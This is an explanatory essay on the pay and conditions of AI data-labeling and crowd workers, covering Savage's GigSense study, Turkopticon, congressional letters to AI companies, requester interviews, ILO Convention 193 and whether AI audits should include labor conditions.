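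A CAREER award from the US National Science Foundation supports this work. As part of the project, Savage also plans to teach unions and other worker groups about AI so that they can object to harmful uses of it. In Northeastern University's *Northeastern researcher creates AI tools that help gig workers solve problems*, she says the tools help workers decide what to "bargain for with the companies." *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (2026), a study of gig work in India, similarly recommends that worker organizations use AI to process complaints in bulk and turn them into evidence.

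Imteyaz, Flores-Saviaga and Savage (2024) tested the second of these tools, GigSense, which gathers posts from Reddit forums that workers choose, plus app-store reviews with three stars or fewer. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, sorts the complaints into categories such as payment or scams and summarizes them. Workers can see a chart of the most common problems, open the original posts, and draft solutions in a shared document. The model also suggests solutions, but the interface ranks them below those from people and shows a warning that they may contain errors.

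Imteyaz and colleagues recruited 24 freelancers through Upwork and gave half of them GigSense. The other half, the control group, used a rebuilt version of We Are Dynamo, an older site where workers posted ideas and voted on them. Everyone had to summarize problems and propose solutions. The GigSense group took a median of 170 seconds and identified ten problems, while the control group took a median of 779 seconds and identified six.

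Much of that advantage may come from GPT-4 writing faster than a person, since GigSense supplied summaries and suggestions for the same tasks the participants had to do. Raters also judged GigSense users' solutions more feasible, with a median of 7 out of 7 against 3. The paper calls this difference significant but gives a p-value of 0.248, far above the usual cutoff of 0.05, so either the number or the conclusion is wrong. The control site scored a median of 14 out of 100 for usability, which suggests that the rebuilt version was a weak competitor. Nobody in the study confronted a platform or won a raise, though one participant hoped that a platform would read the proposals and change its policies.

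Savage still works to help individuals. In October 2025 she spoke at the Vatican's "Digital Rerum Novarum" conference, named after Pope Leo XIII's 1891 encyclical on labor. Notre Dame Law School's *Notre Dame Faculty Contribute to Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence at the Vatican* describes a meeting of fifty experts on AI, peace and social justice. According to Millar, in *From incarcerated to employed*, Savage presented a project that prepares incarcerated people for jobs that require technology. Jesse Nava, whom Millar interviewed, was too intimidated by a first laptop to touch it for a year. Such training may help someone like Nava a great deal, but it does not change what a platform pays.

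### What happened to Turkopticon

The best evidence on whether software can shift power comes from Turkopticon, a project that Savage did not run. Lilly Irani and Six Silberman launched it in 2009, hoping that sharing reviews of requesters would build solidarity among workers. Irani (2025) reports in *Turkopticon* that 20,000 workers used the software each month at its peak. After ten years, it had not led to any organized struggle, and Amazon had done nothing about the harms that workers documented. Irani came to think that Amazon was exploiting the volunteers, who were repairing its marketplace for free.

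In 2019 Irani began handing the project over to workers. Forty of them joined workshops on its future, and they decided to spend grant money on training workers and allies to organize. The new leaders surveyed other workers and chose to focus on mass rejections, a grievance nearly everyone agreed on. In a mass rejection, a requester rejected hundreds of finished tasks at once, so workers lost the pay and their approval ratings fell. The organizers asked Amazon to limit how many of these rejections could count against a worker, and suggested ten a day.

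The organizers gathered a few thousand signatures and met with Amazon over three years, but Amazon made no concrete change. In 2022 the company AI Insights rejected workers' submissions for all 70,000 of its one-cent tasks. Amazon eventually admitted that the rejections were wrong but refused to compensate the workers. The unpaid rewards came to about $700, so the expense probably doesn't explain the refusal. The organizers had some smaller successes, such as getting wrongly suspended accounts reinstated.

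Irani is describing her own project, but she has little reason to exaggerate its failures. Those failures are a problem for the theory behind GigSense, which is that workers lack a quick way to see what they have in common. Turkopticon's users had a decade of shared complaints but no way to make Amazon act on them.

Irani also describes workers who avoided discussing organizing on forums because the arguments could turn vicious, especially over what the minimum pay should be. A chart of complaints might help organizers find a grievance that most people share, as the survey did, but somebody still has to build enough trust to settle the harder questions. Savage seems to recognize this, since the CAREER project involves worker organizations as well as software.

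Organizing also failed to change Amazon's position on mass rejections, and the law gave workers little help. Irani explains that US law guarantees independent contractors no minimum wage and treats them like separate companies, so they risk accusations of price fixing if they set a price together. A tool that helps contractors agree on a pay demand could therefore create legal trouble for them.

### Workers who would rather be left alone

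Savage's lab also wants to "surface hidden labor", but many of the workers don't want the attention. In *Voices of Workers*, Du and Lease (2023) analyzed 26 discussions on a Reddit forum about MTurk, mostly about journalists' requests for interviews or the articles that resulted. Workers rarely welcomed the requests. Some said that journalists had misquoted them, and one found comparisons with slavery offensive. Several thought publicity would cost them money, because bad press might drive requesters away and good press would attract more workers to compete for a limited supply of tasks.

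The forum's users also wanted very different things from MTurk. One worked there to survive without health insurance, and another did tasks over coffee during a daughter's volleyball practice. Du and Lease conclude that no single policy or tool will suit all of them.

The sample somewhat overstates the hostility, because Du and Lease searched for threads containing "journalist" or "interview" and missed workers who never post. Lease also had support from Amazon as an Amazon Scholar. But Irani, who has no such tie, reports the same frustration among the organizers when academics and other outsiders speak for them.

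Savage partly agrees with this complaint, since she too wants people to stop describing crowd workers only as victims. Yet some of the forum's users resented findings like her $2 figure. One user said that studies of "underpaid and overworked" workers were driven by an agenda, and that some requesters had left the platform instead of working out a fair price.

The workers object mainly to publicity they don't control, which doesn't conflict with Savage's demand that platforms pay for all working time. Several forum users told journalists who wanted an interview to post it as a paid task. Sherry Stanley, the first worker to become Turkopticon's lead organizer, chose to write publicly about supporting a family through MTurk in rural West Virginia. Workers who would rather stay private could share anonymized summaries through the lab's proposed time-tracking tool.

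## How have legislators, companies and other researchers responded?

In September 2023, US Senator Edward Markey, Representative Pramila Jayapal and six colleagues cited Savage's research in a letter to nine companies about the people who label their data and check their chatbots. The companies were Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Inflection AI, Scale AI and IBM. The letter (Office of Senator Markey, 2023) cites Toxtli, Suri and Savage for the claim that "as much as a third" of workers' time goes unpaid, and also gives the $1.77 median wage on MTurk.

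In their letter, the lawmakers used both figures to describe the working lives of millions of people in 2023, but the figures came from MTurk alone, and the wage data were more than six years old.

The lawmakers asked how each company sets a fair price for a task, and whether it runs a pilot, tracks workers' time or uses a living-wage calculator. They also asked whether its time estimates allow for training, breaks and messages to requesters. Their questions about appeals covered whether a person reviews every suspension and how much money workers had forfeited in suspended accounts since 2020. The health questions covered sick leave, injuries and support for people who handle traumatic material. The lawmakers also asked how many data workers each company had used each year, in which countries and through which contractors.

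The letter defines "your company" to include contractors, subcontractors and platforms. Without that definition, a company that outsources all its labeling could have answered truthfully that it employs no data workers.

The lawmakers also argued that bad working conditions make AI worse. Rushed workers may let dangerous chatbot answers through, and those with little training may introduce bias. The argument is reasonable, but the letter offers little evidence for it. Its source on rushed workers is a Twitter post by the Alphabet Workers Union. The best example is YouTube, which banned some LGBTQ content because the people rating it lived in a country that censored such content. This shows that the choice of raters matters, but better pay might not have changed their decisions.

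### What the companies answered

The lawmakers asked for written replies by October 11, according to the Office of Representative Jayapal's *Rep. Jayapal, Sen. Markey Lead Colleagues in Demanding Answers from AI Companies* (2023). Later that month, 24 unions and civil society groups told Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, that the companies had "failed to adequately answer". Their letter, Turkopticon's *AI Worker Letter to Schumer*, gives no reasons for this claim.

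The replies to Congress do not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot check them. Computer Weekly's *US civil society groups demand better conditions for AI workers* reports that Scale AI confirmed sending a reply and Microsoft had nothing to share. The other seven companies did not respond to the magazine, though some may still have answered Congress. Jayapal did not tell the magazine whether the replies were satisfactory.

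The first demand in the groups' letter is that Congress prioritize the health, safety and wages of data workers, though most of the letter concerns surveillance of other workers, such as warehouse staff and delivery drivers. The groups sent the letter as Schumer opened a closed-door forum on AI. The forum had 12 industry executives and one labor leader, according to Turkopticon's *20+ Groups Tell Congress*, citing Axios.

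Neither letter has led to much in Congress. In April 2026 the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank focused on workers, noted that the Senate had not yet considered comprehensive AI legislation, though some members had introduced narrower bills on issues such as workplace surveillance.

In 2023 Savage met the Mexican senators Alejandra Lagunes and Gustavo Madero to discuss the future of AI. In 2024 she described herself as part of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental initiative. In July 2025 Savage (2025) posted on the social network Mastodon that she had met Markey and was "grateful & proud" that he had cited her research. She did not mention any bill or company commitment that had resulted from it.

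### The companies' case

Silva's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, written for SOMO, gives a more recent account of what companies say. SOMO contacted seven companies before publication.

Amazon referred SOMO to its supply chain standards, which require suppliers to provide safe conditions and treat workers "with dignity and respect". Appen, which supplies data workers to technology companies, said new pay rates ensure that everyone earns at least the equivalent of the local minimum wage. It also offers counseling and similar services to people on sensitive projects. Scale AI said that people on its Remotasks platform are independent contractors who choose when and how much to work, and that its safeguards keep their earnings at or above local minimums.

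These promises depend on whether the company counts unpaid time. In Silva's account of their replies, neither Appen nor Scale AI explains whether it does. The Philippine workers who told Equal Times they earned less than the legal minimum were labeling data for Scale AI.

The argument from flexibility has support among workers. Most of the MTurk users Moss and colleagues surveyed treated the work as paid leisure, and a fixed schedule would have ruined it for many of them. But a platform can let people choose their hours and still pay them properly for each one.

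Companies can also fairly object when critics judge wages in Nairobi by American standards, but that does not justify paying less than the local legal minimum.

Responsibility for these workers is harder to settle. Google and Meta have answered workers' legal claims by pointing to the contractors who hired those workers. Contractors choose the staff, set the shifts and run the payroll, and a company with many suppliers can't easily supervise them all. SOMO found at least 30 companies supplying data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, and Amazon alone appeared to use 18.

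But buyers can influence pay without employing the workers themselves. In 2023, US workers who were training Google's AI through Appen won a raise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. Google ended the contract the following year, and Appen cut at least 100 direct employees. Google said it wanted to improve efficiency, and the timing does not prove that the raise was the reason. Still, Google provided about 30% of Appen's revenue, and a contractor that relies so heavily on one client has good reason to keep its prices down.

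Companies that buy data work have in some cases accepted a degree of responsibility. Google has adopted guidelines for sourcing data work ethically. The congressional letter cites a 2021 paper on responsible sourcing from the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include technology companies. Microsoft assessed the human rights effects of its AI supply chain and identified low wages, unpaid labor and unsafe conditions. Silva finds too little public information about suppliers to tell whether such efforts change anything.

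Fairwork, a research project that scores companies on their treatment of workers, has assessed four of the 30 suppliers. All four scored below 5 out of 10, and only two guaranteed the minimum wage. Scale AI calls Fairwork's method "overly subjective in key areas".

### Have requesters simply not thought about it?

Savage blames low pay mainly on requesters who misjudge how long tasks take and have not considered the worker's side. *The Problems with Proxies* (Rothschild, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is a good test of this claim. With a class of graduate students, the researchers interviewed 52 American requesters between November 2022 and January 2023. All had bought data work for AI or similar systems, 46 of them on MTurk.

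The interviews mostly support Savage on timing. Twelve requesters roughly guessed how long a task would take, nine timed their lab colleagues, and only three ran a formal pilot with workers. Eleven chose a payment that felt right, such as 50 cents, or a random number. Three divided their budget by the number of tasks.

But 11 others tried to pay their local minimum wage, often $12 an hour, and two aimed slightly higher. These requesters could still underpay workers if they underestimated how long a task would take. If a requester pays $2.40 for a task they expect to take 12 minutes and it takes 20, the worker earns $7.20 an hour instead of $12.

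Few requesters knew much about the workers. One had "no idea" who was doing the tasks, and another called them "strangers on the platform." But one wrote regularly to several workers on disability benefits.

Many requesters thought of the workers as possible cheats. One recorded keystrokes to catch bots and people who were "trying to get their two cents or whatever." Another started adding trick questions after losing trust in the workers. Requesters blamed the worker for bad results but rarely wondered who had produced good ones. Rothschild and colleagues heard no worker described as "good" in any of the interviews.

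Savage's explanation leaves out requesters' suspicion of workers, which also costs workers money. Many requesters did not pay for the screening tests that workers had to pass. One requester rejected any work completed in far less time than its own team had needed, yet someone who draws boxes around objects all day should be faster than a researcher who has drawn a few. A tool that predicts task times could help requesters set better prices, but it would not make them trust the workers.

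The study is less informative about large commercial buyers. Of the 52 requesters, 38 were doing research, and the students found many of them through personal networks. Rothschild and colleagues, whose work Google partly funded, warn that the sample is not representative.

Rothschild and colleagues want requesters to pay for qualification tests, disclose how they screen workers, accept independent audits, and let workers appeal. They also want the law to recognize platform workers as employees, which no software tool could achieve.

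### Carelessness or power?

In *The Hidden Human Cost of AI* (2024), Mark Graham, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute who leads Fairwork, blames an imbalance of power. He points out that companies can easily move standardized data work. If regulation makes it more expensive in Kenya, the jobs can go to India, and if India regulates it too, they can go to the Philippines. Regulators in poorer countries may then have to choose between bad jobs and no jobs.

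Graham agrees with Savage that workers need to act together, but thinks they must do so across borders. Otherwise, a tool that helps Kenyan labelers win a raise could lead companies to move their work elsewhere. This danger is greatest for simple labeling. It is smaller for work that depends on where people live, since a company that wants recordings of West Virginians for a voice assistant cannot get them in Manila.

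Graham would also put more pressure on the companies whose brands consumers know. Rich countries have more leverage over them, because few AI companies would give up the European market to avoid a labor rule. In 2024 he had high hopes for a proposed European Union directive on supply chains, but Silva reports that the EU has since weakened its rules in this area.

Graham's comparison with clothing helps explain how invisibility could keep pay low, which Savage leaves unclear. Campaigns against sweatshops put pressure on well-known brands by embarrassing them. Shoppers can imagine the person who sewed a shoe, but few chatbot users can imagine the person who corrected a chatbot's answers, so AI brands face less pressure. Graham concedes that the campaigns did not end sweatshops.

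In the 2021 paper *Studying Up Machine Learning Data: Why Talk About Bias When We Mean Power?*, Milagros Miceli and colleagues argue that research on datasets should look beyond its usual focus on bias to the working conditions and inequalities behind the data. When researchers look only for bias, they tend to treat the labeler as a source of error and give less attention to the client who wrote the instructions and can refuse payment.

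In their letter, the members of Congress cite this paper but also do some of what Miceli warns against. They ask how companies train data workers to avoid "introducing bias", but not whether workers can challenge instructions they think are biased. Savage is closer to Miceli on this point, since worker-centered design gives workers a say in the goals. Savage and Miceli differ more over causes. If the problem is power, informing a careless requester will help only when that requester is willing to pay more.

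SOMO's findings also point to the power of large buyers. Microsoft is aware of the issue of unpaid labor, since its own assessment identified it. SOMO wants buyers to name their suppliers, give workers a way to report abuse and provide remedies. It also wants competition regulators to consider workers in deals such as Meta's purchase of 49% of Scale AI. After that deal, Google cut ties with Scale AI, and within about a month Scale AI announced cuts affecting 200 employees and 500 subcontractors.

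SOMO says less about the contracts themselves, but it does mention a clause, uncovered by Intercept Brasil, that made workers on a platform Google used give up the right to collective legal action. Savage's tools might help such workers document a shared grievance, but the clause would bar them from taking it to court together.

### The first global treaty on platform work

If work moves whenever one country raises its standards, many countries need to raise them together. The International Labour Organization (ILO) took a step toward this on June 12, 2026, by adopting Convention No. 193, its first binding standard on platform work. According to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026), the vote was 406 to 8 with 36 abstentions, and the treaty covers online work such as data labeling. The United States voted against it and the United Kingdom abstained.

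The treaty applies to self-employed people as well as employees. De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, considers this the treaty's central achievement, because platforms have often avoided labor law by calling workers contractors. Governments must now classify workers mainly by how they actually work and get paid, under the treaty's terms. De Stefano, a law professor, helped the workers' side in the negotiations, so his reading may be generous.

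The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) gives crowd workers much less on pay than Savage wants. It guarantees the minimum wage only to people in an employment relationship. For everyone else, governments must "give consideration" to one. The convention also does not require platforms to pay for time spent searching for tasks. A country could therefore comply while most of what Savage calls invisible labor stayed unpaid.

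The treaty would give workers more help with appeals. They could ask for a review with "appropriate human involvement" when an automated system withholds their money or closes their account. This might not have helped with mass rejections on MTurk, because the requester decided whether to approve the work. The treaty sets no specific duties for clients who buy work through a platform, so it does not directly meet SOMO's demand that large technology companies answer for their suppliers.

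The treaty binds only countries that ratify it. It takes effect a year after two countries have ratified it, so it cannot bind anyone before June 2027. In September 2026, unions in Mauritius were still pressing their government to ratify, according to BWI's *Mauritius*. The ILO also ran out of time to finish a companion document with detailed guidance. Until enough countries join, companies can still move work to places with weaker rules.

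### Should AI audits cover labor conditions?

An AI audit usually examines how a system affects its users or the people it makes decisions about. Official guidance has often left out the workers who help build AI systems. Rothschild and colleagues point out that the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights does not specifically acknowledge data workers.

There is a good technical reason to include some of the data workers' conditions. Some requesters reject any label that differs from the majority's answer. The finished dataset then makes the labelers look more certain than they were, and it may omit the views of a minority who understood the material best. An auditor can't detect this from the remaining labels, so they need to know who did the work, how much time the workers had and why the requester rejected some of it. Data workers also check whether chatbot answers are dangerous,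 so their deadlines can affect safety.

Better data gives some companies a reason to raise pay, but not all. One requester calculated that it was cheaper to pay much more for MTurk's "Master" workers because their results were so much better. Another company might find cheap labels good enough, and it would then have no reason to raise wages if data quality were the only concern. Fair pay therefore needs to be a requirement in its own right, and people who understand labor law should check it.

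Graham contrasts labor conditions with worries about existential risk, and says "the real risks of AI are already right here in the present." The case for disclosure does not depend on that comparison, because a regulator can require a company both to report what its data workers earn and to test its models for dangerous abilities.

Companies' more serious objection is that disclosure could reveal their plans to competitors. In 2025 Amazon, Google and Meta refused to say which annotation services they used. The worry has some basis, since Google reportedly left Scale AI partly to keep Meta from learning its priorities. Companies could give supplier names to a regulator in confidence and publish only aggregate figures, such as the number of workers in each country and their median pay. The pay figure should account for all working time, including unpaid time.
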